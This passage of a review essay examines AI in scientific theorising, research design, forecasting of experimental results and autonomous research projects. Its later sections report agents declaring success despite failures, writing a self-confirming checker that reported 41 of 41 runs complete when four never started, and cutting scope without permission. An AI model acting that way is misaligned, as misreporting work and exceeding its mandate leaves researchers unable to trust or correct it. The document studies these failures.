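The human pattern is closer to what a good researcher should do, since someone whose predictions came true has less reason to start again. The distance measure can't show that the models were more open-minded, because a model that writes a fresh answer to each request will produce a large distance even if its theory stays the same. Li and colleagues suggest that the models may have treated the request as a new writing task, even though their first answer was still in the conversation.

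The survey was also an unusual setting for people, who had invented their theories about an hour earlier and had no reputation at stake. Scholars who have defended a theory in print for years would presumably give it up less easily. Raters scored the people's revised theories higher than their first ones. But no participant, human or AI, had to make new predictions from a revised theory, so it is unknown whether any of the revisions made a theory more accurate.

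### The argument that models can only recombine

Choosing among 13 given variables is far from inventing a theory, and some scholars argue that language models will never invent one. Zhang calls AI an excellent "articulator" of theory but not a creator. When asked for a theory, it takes a known concept, such as Pierre Bourdieu's social field, and describes how X shapes Y through Z. The result is well organised and plausible, but every part comes from existing work. Zhang contrasts this with Mark Granovetter's 1973 argument that acquaintances can be more useful than close friends because they know people we don't, and with Charles Tilly's account of how groups preserve inequality by keeping opportunities for their own members. According to Zhang, nobody could have derived either theory from the earlier literature.

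Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, give a fuller version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model learns to predict the next word, so what it acquires is a record of which words go together in existing text.
2. Existing text contains what people have already thought.
3. The model can't test a claim against the world, so it treats common claims as true.
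4. It can therefore restate and mix old ideas, but can't produce new knowledge except by a fluke.
5. People can produce new knowledge, because they hold beliefs that go beyond the data and run experiments to find out whether they are right.

They ask the reader to imagine a language model trained on everything written by 1633. It would reject Galileo's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun, because centuries of books supported the opposite view. Their example of human theorising is the Wright brothers, who divided the problem of flight into lift, propulsion and steering, and so knew which experiments to run.

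Models learn to predict the next word in the first stage of training. Developers then train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers and reward correct answers, however common or rare their wording. Felin and Holweg wrote about the systems of early 2024, and they allow that future systems might be able to imitate the kind of reasoning they consider unique to people.

Suppose science has settled at a local optimum, where no small change would improve its theories but a very different framework would be better. Mabrok (2026) argues in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* that a model trained on the literature will then mostly generate ideas near that optimum, because its examples come from there.

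Mabrok thinks a model could help science escape established frameworks. The literature contains abandoned ideas, such as the theory of lift that the engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed in 1894 and Cambridge physicists dismissed. A model could connect such an idea to a current problem that nobody had thought to apply it to. It could also look for patterns in the failures that existing theories can't explain, or develop physics from a different historical starting point. These are mostly proposals rather than results. Mabrok adds that models have no careers or grants to protect, so they don't face the pressures that keep scientists within those frameworks. But they can reproduce the habits those pressures create, and the shortage of null hypotheses that Bao and colleagues found may be an example.

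*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) provides some evidence that AI models don't always give the most common answer. It describes problems in which the stated constraints sometimes rule out the usual answer. In one set, three commercial models answered correctly in 159 of 162 cases where the usual answer was wrong. However, the researchers had supplied the constraints, and noticing which constraints matter is a large part of theorising. Galileo is also a demanding standard, since most scholars who had read the same books in 1633 would have failed the test too.

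**Recombination and originality.** If this argument is right, it is hard to say what would count as an original theory. Max Weber's writing on social closure, the practice of excluding outsiders from a group's advantages, is an obvious precursor of Tilly's account. Elsewhere in the same paper, Zhang even describes theory generation as the "creative recombination of ideas". Unless critics can say in advance which combinations are original, they can dismiss any theory from a machine as recombination while praising any theory from a person as original.

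### Abduction and the missing leap

Another version of the argument relies on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction works out what follows from a rule, and induction infers a rule from repeated cases. Abduction proposes an explanation for a surprising fact, as when the sociologist guesses that a closed college emptied the town. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, discuss a paper in which Tom Zahavy argues that language models are good at induction and improving at deduction but can't perform abduction. Zahavy's example is Einstein, who arrived at a central principle of general relativity by imagining what a falling observer would feel. On this view, a model without a body can't do the same.

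Zheng-Xin replies that the physicist Richard Feynman later reached the same equations by a largely deductive route, without needing to imagine falling. Balani and Panda add that Max Planck was working on a mathematical problem, without drawing on bodily experience, when he proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy in discrete units. They conclude that models lack a penalty for being wrong that is large enough to make them give up a rule.

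Planck's radical new assumption also came from a mixture of data, an existing method and a guess. Balani and Panda describe how he adopted Ludwig Boltzmann's method of counting the possible arrangements of a system, despite earlier doubts about it. Planck already had a formula that fitted the latest measurements and was looking for a theory to explain it.

Luciano Floridi and colleagues, whom Balani and Panda also discuss, object that a good hypothesis from a model doesn't prove that the model performed abduction. It may have used patterns in text that already contained many explanations. The objection may be right, but it concerns how models produce new theories rather than whether they can. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes the supposed limit as still under debate, since laboratory tests have confirmed some of Co-Scientist's predictions.

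### Proofs of long-open problems

Mathematics is a cleaner test because everyone can agree on what was unknown beforehand. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The following month, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. This conjecture, open since the late 1970s, is that certain formulas cannot be computed by any short sequence of additions and multiplications.

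The invariant subspace problem is whether every operator of a certain kind leaves some smaller part of its space in place. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an Anthropic model settled the problem in December by constructing an operator that doesn't.

Nobody had written these proofs before, so the models can't have been restating them. All three also have versions that passed a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows, so they are correct and not just persuasive. The claim that language models can't produce new knowledge is therefore false, at least in mathematics. Even if the models only combined known techniques, as most human proofs do, that was enough to settle problems mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, so it is not much of a limit.

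What the proofs imply about creating concepts is less clear. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) argues that neither induction, deduction nor abduction alone can account for new mathematical content, and describes four routes by which it arises. A proof checker confirms that an argument works but doesn't identify the route that led to it.

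These cases are also poor guides to social theory for two reasons. First, people had already posed the questions and agreed that they mattered, and Felin and Holweg regard formulating a problem as a higher skill than solving one. Second, a computer could check the answers, so a system could try many approaches and discard the failures. The sociologist had no famous unsolved question about two market towns to start from, and no program can verify an explanation of why young people stay away.

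### Theories that face new experiments

Cognitive science lies in between. An agent can test a theory of how people choose by writing it as a program, recruiting participants online and comparing the program's choices with theirs, though no computer can prove the theory. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AUTOCOG, a system they built that does all of this.

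In the task, people choose between two products after seeing ratings from several experts and how reliable each expert is. Psychologists already had three main theories of how people choose. In take-the-best, they follow the most reliable expert who favours one product over the other. In tallying, they count all the experts equally. In the weighted-additive theory, they add up the ratings and give reliable experts more weight.

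The researchers supply the task, the range of permitted experiments, the form that a theory can take and two starting theories. AUTOCOG, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, then repeats four steps:

1. An agent designs an experiment on which the two current theories disagree.
2. The system recruits participants and collects their choices.
3. An agent compares the choices with each theory's predictions and works out where the weaker one went wrong.
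4. Another agent revises or replaces the weaker theory.

Jagadish and colleagues first tested the system on simulated participants who followed a known strategy. After five cycles with noise-free data, the better of its two final theories was statistically indistinguishable from the true strategy. The system also recovered odd strategies, such as alternating between the options regardless of the ratings. A strategy of going against the majority of experts was harder to detect, and the researchers extended the search to 20 cycles. These tests matter to the recombination argument because a language model would be unlikely to suggest such strategies unless the data supported them.

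With 250 real participants, AUTOCOG produced a theory that unites the three existing ones. Each expert's weight is their reliability raised to a power, k, that varies from person to person. For two experts with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, a k of 0 gives both a weight of 1, which is tallying. A k of 1 gives weights of 0.9 and 0.6, as in the weighted-additive theory. A k of 10 gives about 0.35 and 0.006, so the more reliable expert decides almost everything, as in take-the-best. The new theory also predicted choices in an older study better than any of the three. Two other teams had already reached a similar model by different methods, although their work appeared after Gemini's training data ended.

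A second run used ratings on a longer scale and led to a theory of diminishing returns, in which the step from 0 to 1 matters more than the step from 4 to 5. The loop ended with two theories with equal errors, and the researchers chose this one after inspecting plots of the predictions. They preregistered its predictions and tested them on new participants. When one product had an advantage low on the scale and the other had an equal advantage high on the scale, participants chose the first 58 per cent of the time. The theory also predicted that adding the same amount to every rating would weaken a preference. This received only marginal support, as the preferred option's share fell from 77.4 to 74.5 per cent.

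Jagadish and colleagues point out that diminishing sensitivity is already central to prospect theory, a well-known account of decisions under risk. AUTOCOG's contribution was to find it in a task where the standard theories did not include it. This may be recombination by Zhang's standard, but it was also a new prediction that largely held up.

In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) applied a similar system, Auto-Psych, to three classic topics: which sequences of coin flips look random, how people interpret ambiguous descriptions, and how they generalise from a few example numbers. Auto-Psych ran on Claude Opus 5.5 for coins and numbers and on Gemini 3.8 Flash for descriptions. For the number topic, it used 272,700 existing responses instead of recruiting people. On each topic, its best theory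 predicted people's answers better than the published theories it began with. The researchers also ran a preregistered follow-up on ambiguous descriptions with 1,108 people, and two of three new theories beat the best of the starting ones.

The winning theory about coins has 17 adjustable parameters for the whole group and six more for each participant, whereas no published theory in the comparison had more than seven in total. Prystawski and colleagues removed the theory's parts one at a time to test whether they were all necessary. Removing a few made no difference, but the predictions soon got worse. In the survey on inequality research, complexity had no such connection with accuracy. This may be because Auto-Psych kept a theory only if it predicted the data well, while the models in the survey could add causal paths without penalty. Both closed-loop systems thus provide an external penalty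 for error, which Balani and Panda think language models lack.

Good predictions don't guarantee a good explanation. Prystawski and colleagues acknowledge that their system's theories may not satisfy psychologists who want to understand the mind, and Jagadish and colleagues have no automatic check that a theory's program matches its verbal description. The systems beat theories that researchers had published years earlier, often with simplicity as one of their aims. But as Li and colleagues note, neither project had a human-led counterpart, so it is unknown how well a team of psychologists would have done with the same starting theories, participants and computing power.

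## Choosing a research design

To test the theory that a college closure keeps young people away because they form ties elsewhere, the sociologist has to make five decisions.

The first decision is what to compare. Two market towns differ in too many ways for us to learn much from comparing their return rates, so the study needs many towns that lost a college and many similar ones that kept theirs. The second decision is what to measure. "Return" could mean living in the town at 30 or ever having moved back, and official records may miss people who move in with their parents. The third decision is which identification strategy to use, such as difference-in-differences.

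For the sample size, a common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two percentages:

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. If 30 per cent return without a closure and 25 per cent with one, p is 0.275, d is 0.05, and n is about 1,280. Halving the difference would roughly quadruple n. The rule also assumes that people are independent, but everyone in a town experiences the same closure, so a sample of 2,560 people from two towns is not much better than a sample of two people.

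The sociologist should also decide before collecting data which result would count against the theory. A large study that put the fall in return rates below one percentage point would count against it, but a small study that found no significant difference would not, because it could easily have missed a real difference.

### Causal diagrams

In a causal diagram, an arrow from one thing to another means that the first affects the second. The sociologist's diagram might contain these arrows:

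- closure → ties elsewhere → return
- local decline → closure, and local decline → return
- closure → regeneration grant ← low return

The diagram shows which variables to adjust for. Local decline affects both the closure and the return rate, so the sociologist should compare towns that were declining equally fast. Adjusting for ties elsewhere would be a mistake, because it would remove the effect the sociologist wants to measure. Studying only towns that received the grant would also be a mistake. If towns qualify by losing a college or by having few returners, the towns in the sample that kept their college will mostly have few returners, so closures will look harmless.

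Zhang's scholar-skill draws causal diagrams, lists the variables to adjust for and picks from thirteen identification strategies. It then writes the code in two statistical languages, states the assumptions and includes some tests of them. But the arrows in a diagram are causal claims about the world, and a model may base them on what usually causes what in its training text. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports that in earlier tests, language models relied on such expectations and often failed to revise them when the evidence disagreed.

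### Difference-in-differences by hand

Suppose one region reopens its colleges and a neighbouring region does not. In the first, the share of young leavers who return rises from 40 to 50 per cent. In the second, the control region, it rises from 42 to 47 per cent. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

effect = (50 − 40) − (47 − 42) = 10 − 5 = 5 percentage points

The control region's rise is used to estimate how much the first region would have risen without the reopening. This works only if both regions would have changed by the same amount without it. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. If the first region was already gaining 3 points more per period than its neighbour, it would have gained 5 + 3 = 8 points without the reopening. The effect is then 10 − 8 = 2 points, less than half the first estimate.

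The four percentages are the same in both cases. Data from earlier years would help, and an agent can plot them and test whether the trends differed. But trends that ran in parallel for a decade can separate in the year the colleges reopen, for instance because a large employer arrived that year. Someone has to know about the employer, or know to ask why the government reopened the colleges when it did. Zhang says the judgment about whether parallel trends holds in a particular place "is not in the code."

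### Choosing an identification strategy

*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tested whether a model could specify a whole research design, using 174 questions from political science papers and textbooks. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 received each question with its data set and a description of the variables, and had to name the strategy, the exact quantity to estimate, the variables and the controls. It got credit for the whole design only if every part matched the answer key.

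| Strategy | What it might mean in the town project | Right strategy | Whole design right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | Compare changes in towns that lost a college with changes in towns that kept one | 94% | 60% |
| Regression discontinuity | If a rule closes colleges with under 500 students, compare towns just either side of that number | 95% | 11% |
| Instrumental variable | Use something that led to closures but could affect return in no other way, such as unsafe concrete in the building | 86% | 36% |
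| Adjustment for measured differences | Compare towns with similar wages, size and trains, and assume that nothing else matters | 40% | 30% |
| All questions | | 81% | 38% |

The model was better at this than the last row suggests. Of its 33 wrong strategies, 24 came from one set of textbook questions about home visits to infants, where it called the study a randomised trial. Sawarni and colleagues suspect that the word "assignment" in the questions misled it. The model may also have recognised the programme, which was tested in a randomised trial before statisticians altered the data to make an exercise. On the other 150 questions it named the right strategy 94 per cent of the time. The very low score for regression discontinuity is mostly due to terminology. In 28 of the 44 cases the model called the result a "local average treatment effect", a label that many economists use for these designs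 but the answer key does not.

Other errors were more serious. GPT-5.3 left out a necessary control variable in 42 cases, though it included a harmful one in only ten. A study of how sisters affect men's views on gender roles had used the sex of the next-younger sibling as an instrument, because it is close to random. The model missed this and simply adjusted for measured differences. Finding a source of near-random variation is often the cleverest part of a design, but only 22 questions were of this kind.

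A data set also gives hints, since a column that records a cutoff or a lottery suggests a strategy. In *InterveneBench*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026) removed these hints by giving 12 models only a description of a real policy, its setting and the aim of the research. They asked each model to propose a design and compared the proposals with the designs of the published studies. On 74 papers from 2025, GPT-5.1 had the highest overall score, 0.578 out of 1, but chose the published strategy only 49 per cent of the time. No model working alone chose it more than 54 per cent of the time. Choosing difference-in-differences every time would have matched 57 per cent of the studies, because 42 of the 74 used it.

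Shi and colleagues then built a system of seven agents around each model. One agent writes a theory, another chooses a method to fit it, and others invent practice data, run the analysis on it and criticise the result. The system raised GPT-5.1's overall score to 0.665, but its score for choosing a strategy rose only to 52 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved more at choosing a strategy, from 52 to 65 per cent.

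Neither study had human researchers take the test given to the AI agents. People supplied the answer keys, but these contain only one design for each question, and another researcher might have chosen an equally good alternative. The scores therefore measure agreement with published work, and it is unclear how high an economist would score. Both studies predate the strongest current models.

### Finding flaws, and planning laboratory work

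Finding flaws is easier to score, because an experimenter can plant them. Zhang, Xie and colleagues wrote a short, sound difference-in-differences study of an environmental policy for *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026), then made eleven versions with one flaw each. Some versions lacked a piece of evidence, such as a robustness check, and others described a faulty method in ordinary prose. In an early version of the test, the planted sentences contained the phrases that the detector searched for, and it found every flaw, so the researchers rewrote the sentences.

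A keyword search found two of the eleven flaws. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, found nine when given the whole paper and asked once to assess it, and all eleven when asked about each assumption separately. The team's own system, ARGUS, found eight. It missed the other three because it first looks for relevant passages and gives no rating if it finds none.

The questions would suit the sociologist's study well. Did teenagers start leaving after the council announced the closure but before it happened? Did students from towns that lost a college fill places in the comparison towns? Did another policy begin in the same year? However, in 25 of 33 assessments of five real economics papers, ARGUS gave a higher risk rating than the one two human annotators had agreed on. A researcher could use it to find passages to recheck, but its ratings would make most studies seem worse than experts think they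 are.

Zhang notes that agents have planned chemistry experiments and carried them out with robotic equipment since 2023. Jedlička treats these "self-driving" laboratories as a separate class of AI system because they act on the physical world. If a robot can execute a plan, the plan is at least complete and feasible. But these demonstrations did not show that the plans were good, because they did not compare them with plans made by chemists for the same goal and equipment.

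### Early forecasts of experimental results

Researchers with more ideas than money have to guess which experiments will work. If models could forecast results, they could help with that choice.

In BrainBench, an early test from neuroscience released in 2024, participants see two versions of a paper's abstract, one with the real result and one with an altered result, and pick the real one. BrainGPT, a language model with extra training on neuroscience papers, was more accurate than human experts, according to *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025). The human scores came from 171 neuroscientists. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that even GPT-2, a small and by then very old model, could rival or exceed those scores after training on two decades of neuroscience papers. It did about as well when the researchers reversed the order of the text in training. A high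 score may therefore require only good statistical associations between methods and results. Such associations are useful for forecasting, but a high score is poor evidence that a model can reason through an experiment.

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues) had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 survey experiments. It gave GPT-4 the profiles of a representative sample of Americans and the experimental materials, then compared the simulated answers between conditions. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. The final version, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), found that GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people but consistently overestimated the size of effects. A correlation can't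 reveal this overestimation, because forecasts of 2, 4 and 6 points correlate perfectly with true effects of 1, 2 and 3.

The experiments were mostly surveys. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that GPT-4's forecasts correlated weakly with the results of field experiments, which observe people in real settings, and with differences in effect between demographic groups. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78 per cent accuracy on 276 field experiments, with less accurate predictions on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. But the experiments came from well-known economics papers, which the models may have been trained on.

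Simulated answers can also be close to the real ones and still give the wrong effect. Suppose support for a policy is 50 per cent among people who saw nothing and 55 per cent among those who read an argument for it. A simulation that gives 52 per cent for both groups is close to each figure but shows no effect. One that gives 60 and 65 per cent is ten points too high for each group but gets the five-point effect right. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026), choosing the prompts that produced the most realistic answers made the estimated effects less accurate.

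### Leakage

A model whose training data include a published result is recalling that result rather than forecasting it. Researchers call this leakage, and the simplest guard is to test a model only on results released after its training data end. Leakage can still occur because findings often circulate before publication. Economists often share working papers for years first, so a "2025 paper" may have been online in 2023. Findings also appear in talks, abstracts and news reports.

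*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) used several safeguards against the models already having the results. Vivalt collected trials whose results first appeared in 2026 and searched for earlier disclosures in companion papers, conference programmes and the press. The models had no web access and had to report any result they recalled. They reported none for the trials in the sample but some for trials Vivalt had already excluded, which suggests that asking them was worthwhile. The models that wrote the forecasting questions saw the researchers' plans but not the finished papers, so the wording couldn't hint at the answers. Vivalt also removed up to half of the papers, starting with those the models had forecast best, and the forecasts for the rest still beat a simple benchmark.

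Excluding papers that a model may have seen in training shrinks the sample. Only 21 papers were recent enough to test GPT-6 Astra, whose training data run to April 2026, and those papers will be useless for testing models trained after they were published. Running new experiments avoids this problem but is practical only in fields where experiments are cheap.

### Newer forecasts in economics and natural science

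Vivalt's models read each trial's plan and forecast the effects in standard deviations, which makes different outcomes comparable. If test scores have a standard deviation of 20 marks, an effect of 0.05 standard deviations is one mark. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053, compared with 0.082 for a benchmark that always predicted the average effect in the other papers. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for that benchmark and 0.040 for always predicting zero.

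The forecasts thus removed about 40 per cent of the benchmark's squared error, a real gain, though the median error is tiny largely because most effects in economics are small. The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Each model gave ranges meant to contain the result 80 per cent of the time, and for five of the six models they did so between 75 and 83 per cent of the time. For GPT-5.1, the oldest, the figure was 65 per cent. Vivalt did not collect human forecasts for these trials. The results also cover only the 1,459 of the 14,103 original questions whose outcomes Vivalt could match to a researcher's plan, and these may be easier to predict.

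*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human experts on 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025, and both did poorly. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered between 14 and 26 per cent correctly, while experts in the relevant subfields answered about 20 per cent correctly. Two fifths of the questions were multiple choice with three or four options, so guessing on those alone would give an overall score of 10 to 13 per cent.

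The experts could tell which of their answers were likely to be right. Their accuracy was about 5 per cent on questions they rated impossible to answer without doing the experiment, and about 80 per cent on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 per cent whatever rating the models gave. But the models did better on questions the experts had rated predictable, so a biologist could make a model more useful by choosing which questions to ask it.

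This seems to conflict with the well-judged ranges in Vivalt's study, but those economics forecasts came mostly from newer models, and it is easier to state a range for an effect that is probably small than to know whether a particular answer about a chemical reaction is right. In Sehwag and colleagues' test, background facts chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while background the models wrote themselves usually lowered it.

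### Forecasts of AI research

AI research is a convenient field for forecasting, because a computer can run the experiment. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed a model two competing ideas from a paper and asked which had performed better. They asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so guessing at random each time would score 25 per cent rather than 50. GPT-4.1 was right on 52 per cent of pairs before extra training and 77 per cent after training on 6,000 earlier pairs.

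On 45 pairs of ideas about language processing, the trained system, which could also search earlier papers, scored 64.4 per cent, while the majority vote of five researchers scored 48.9 per cent, no better than chance. The difference is only seven pairs, and the researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair. Still, experts also misjudged untried ideas in the 2025 study by Si and colleagues. The system was right on 63.6 per cent of another 35 ideas whose results nobody had published, so leakage can't explain its success there. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to much smaller models, with 11,488 pairs.

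Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked models to predict how changes to machine-learning programs would affect performance, including the size of the effect as well as its direction. Models proposed 288 changes, and the researchers ran them all. Without special training, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the direction correctly for 82 per cent of the changes, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in the effects. GPT-6 Astra's figures were 76 per cent and 38 per cent. Half of the changes were meant to make the program worse, which may have made the direction easier to predict than if all had been sincere attempts at improvement. The study did not include human forecasts.

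All five models in the study underestimated large effects, whereas GPT-4 had overestimated effects in social science. A constant bias matters little for choosing among ideas, since it leaves their order unchanged. Bansal and colleagues calculate that, under simple assumptions, Opus 5.5's top-ranked idea would achieve about 70 per cent of the gain of the best idea available. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), giving models the records of earlier experiments improved their ranking of new ones and raised the best gain found with a fixed number of experiments by 15.8 per cent.

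### Using a forecast in the design

The sociologist can't test the theory by asking a model how young people would answer. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka conclude from earlier evaluations that simulated participants are an unreliable substitute for real ones. They propose adding model predictions to human data instead. For example, the sociologist might test whether a letter about local jobs makes people more willing to move back. If a model predicts a rise of 8 points across thousands of simulated people, and a smaller group of real participants shows that its predictions are 3 points too high, the corrected estimate is 5 points. When the predictions closely follow real people's answers, this estimate can be more precise than one from the real participants alone, so the study may need fewer of them. Otherwise, the simulated answers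 add little, and the money is better spent recruiting more people.

Vivalt suggests also using forecasts to choose the topic, by putting more effort into questions where the model's forecast range is wide and the answer could change a policy. But a narrow range can be wrong, and a researcher who runs only the experiments with wide ranges will never discover those errors. That researcher would miss results that overturn what everyone expected, which are among the most valuable in science.

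## What happened when agents ran whole projects

Suppose the sociologist compares 12 towns that lost a college with 12 that kept one, and finds no difference in how many young people return. The theory may be wrong, or 24 towns may be too few to show the effect. The sociologist has to decide whether to collect more data, change the measure or give up the idea, and later whether the result is good enough to publish. Tests of single tasks rarely require such decisions, because the experimenter supplies a clean starting point and the test ends when the agent answers. An agent running a whole project has to decide when to drop an idea, what evidence would settle the question and when to stop, and an early mistake can spoil all the work that follows.

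The first trials went badly. In *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet*, Trehan and Chopra describe how six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code tried to turn four machine-learning ideas into papers. Three ideas failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, where all 48 accepted papers listed an AI model as first author (*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, 2025). The six agents tended to depart from their plans under pressure and to declare success despite obvious failures. In AI Digest's *Research Robots*, a group of models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 recruited 39 people for an experiment but left out the experimental condition, so they had nothing to compare.

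People seemed to do better than agents on longer projects. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises tests of models from 2024 and 2025, in which agents did better than human experts at AI research tasks when time limits were short and worse when they were long.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues gave newer agents much more time in their shadow evaluations, which used research questions from two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far those personas can be controlled. The other was about how to detect when new data differ from what a model expects, for a type of model that makes predictions from tables. The researchers who wrote the papers worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

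Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program. It had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 of model credit, further credit for computing, and access to the open web. It could also send drafts to several AI reviewers. The researchers intervened three times, to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable rewrite.

The authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

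| Criterion | Personas | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |

Both graders praised the literature reviews and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents also ran hundreds of experiments and fixed every technical fault except one bug. This surprised the researchers' collaborators. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about it beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents began to struggle when their first ideas didn't work.

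### Ideas dropped too soon and papers kept too long

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five kinds of failure:

1. The agents misjudged what a publishable paper needs. They relied on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets and presented weak negative results as real findings.
2. They did not respond creatively to criticism. When AI reviewers found a serious flaw, the agents added caveats or narrowed the claim instead of redesigning the experiment.
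3. They did not start again. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no approach of this kind would work.
4. They managed their resources poorly. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five, and both agents finished with more than half their model credit unspent.
5. They lost track of instructions. Both papers broke the nine-page limit, which alone would have led the conference to reject them without review.

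The first and third failures made each other worse. Suppose a quick test has a 30 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. An agent that drops an idea after one failed test will discard 70 per cent of its good ideas. Because the agents tried their most ambitious ideas first, they discarded those first and settled on weaker ones. One grader, Viet Nguyen, called the step from a few failed signals to the claim that none could work "a huge leap". Bao and colleagues found that models rarely predict that an effect will be absent, but these agents were quick to conclude that there was no effect.

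Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent program, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the first agent's problems. This agent had the opposite problem with its budget. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left for testing its chosen solution at scale. It found a real data set with the kind of change it was meant to detect, whereas the first agent had relied mainly on artificial changes. But its experiments were still too small, and its paper made no new contribution.

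### Objections to the grading

The graders may have marked the papers down because an AI had written them or because they preferred their own approach. However, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the same objections, such as the "hand-picked" traits in the personas paper. This is only partly reassuring, because nobody tested whether that reviewer would accept a good paper. Another AI reviewer did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

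The trial's bigger limitation is that no human team tried to answer the same questions in six days for $3,000. The original authors had spent months on their papers and used far more computing. The trial therefore shows that the agents fell short of a leading conference's standard, but not that people would have done better under the same limits. However, the agents stopped exploring after a few hours, so lack of time is a weak explanation for their results.

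Both questions were about machine learning, so the results may not apply to other fields. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, which could have affected how they designed the trial and read the logs. They have released the reviews and logs so others can check their work.

### When scientists supply the direction

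In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) did more of the upstream work for the agents. They asked scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, to propose a follow-up to each of 15 papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. The scientists also listed the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. Nine agents received the original paper, its code and data, the proposed direction and all the conditions. The agents had no time limit, and the researchers relaunched any that stopped early, up to five times.

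About half of the projects still involved choosing a research design. For example, an agent might have to decide which experiments would show how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate.

Some conditions covered integrity, such as whether the numbers in the paper matched the logs. Others covered the direction, including the required files and the scientist's standard for success. GPT-6 Astra judged every paper four times.

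| Agent | Integrity conditions met | Direction conditions met | Papers meeting every integrity condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 84% | 11 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 80% | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 75% | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 71% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 60% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 52% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 67% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57% | 53% | 0 |
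| GLM 5.3 | 54% | 44% | 0 |

None of the 135 papers met every condition, but this standard is very strict. An agent with an 84 per cent chance of meeting each of 20 independent conditions would meet all 20 only about 3 per cent of the time (0.84^20). Some conditions concern record-keeping, such as a timestamped plan, and 128 papers had inadequate files or records. When Lee and colleagues required only 90 per cent of the conditions for scientific success, 12 papers passed, four of them by GPT-6 Astra.

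GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the top scorer, so it may have favoured its own work. No scientist wrote a follow-up under the same conditions, and a human paper might also have failed some of them.

Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions and found that the agents checked their own work too leniently in 58. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four types of model at two sizes, but its program scheduled only one size. It then wrote a checker that took its list of experiments from the same program, so the checker could not detect any that the program had left out. The checker reported 41 out of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started.

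In 34 of the 64 cases, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement and reported the shortfall instead of trying to fix it. In 21, it cut the scope of the work without permission. Spending more time did not seem to help, since the papers an agent spent longer on were no better than its others.

### When the agent has a score to beat

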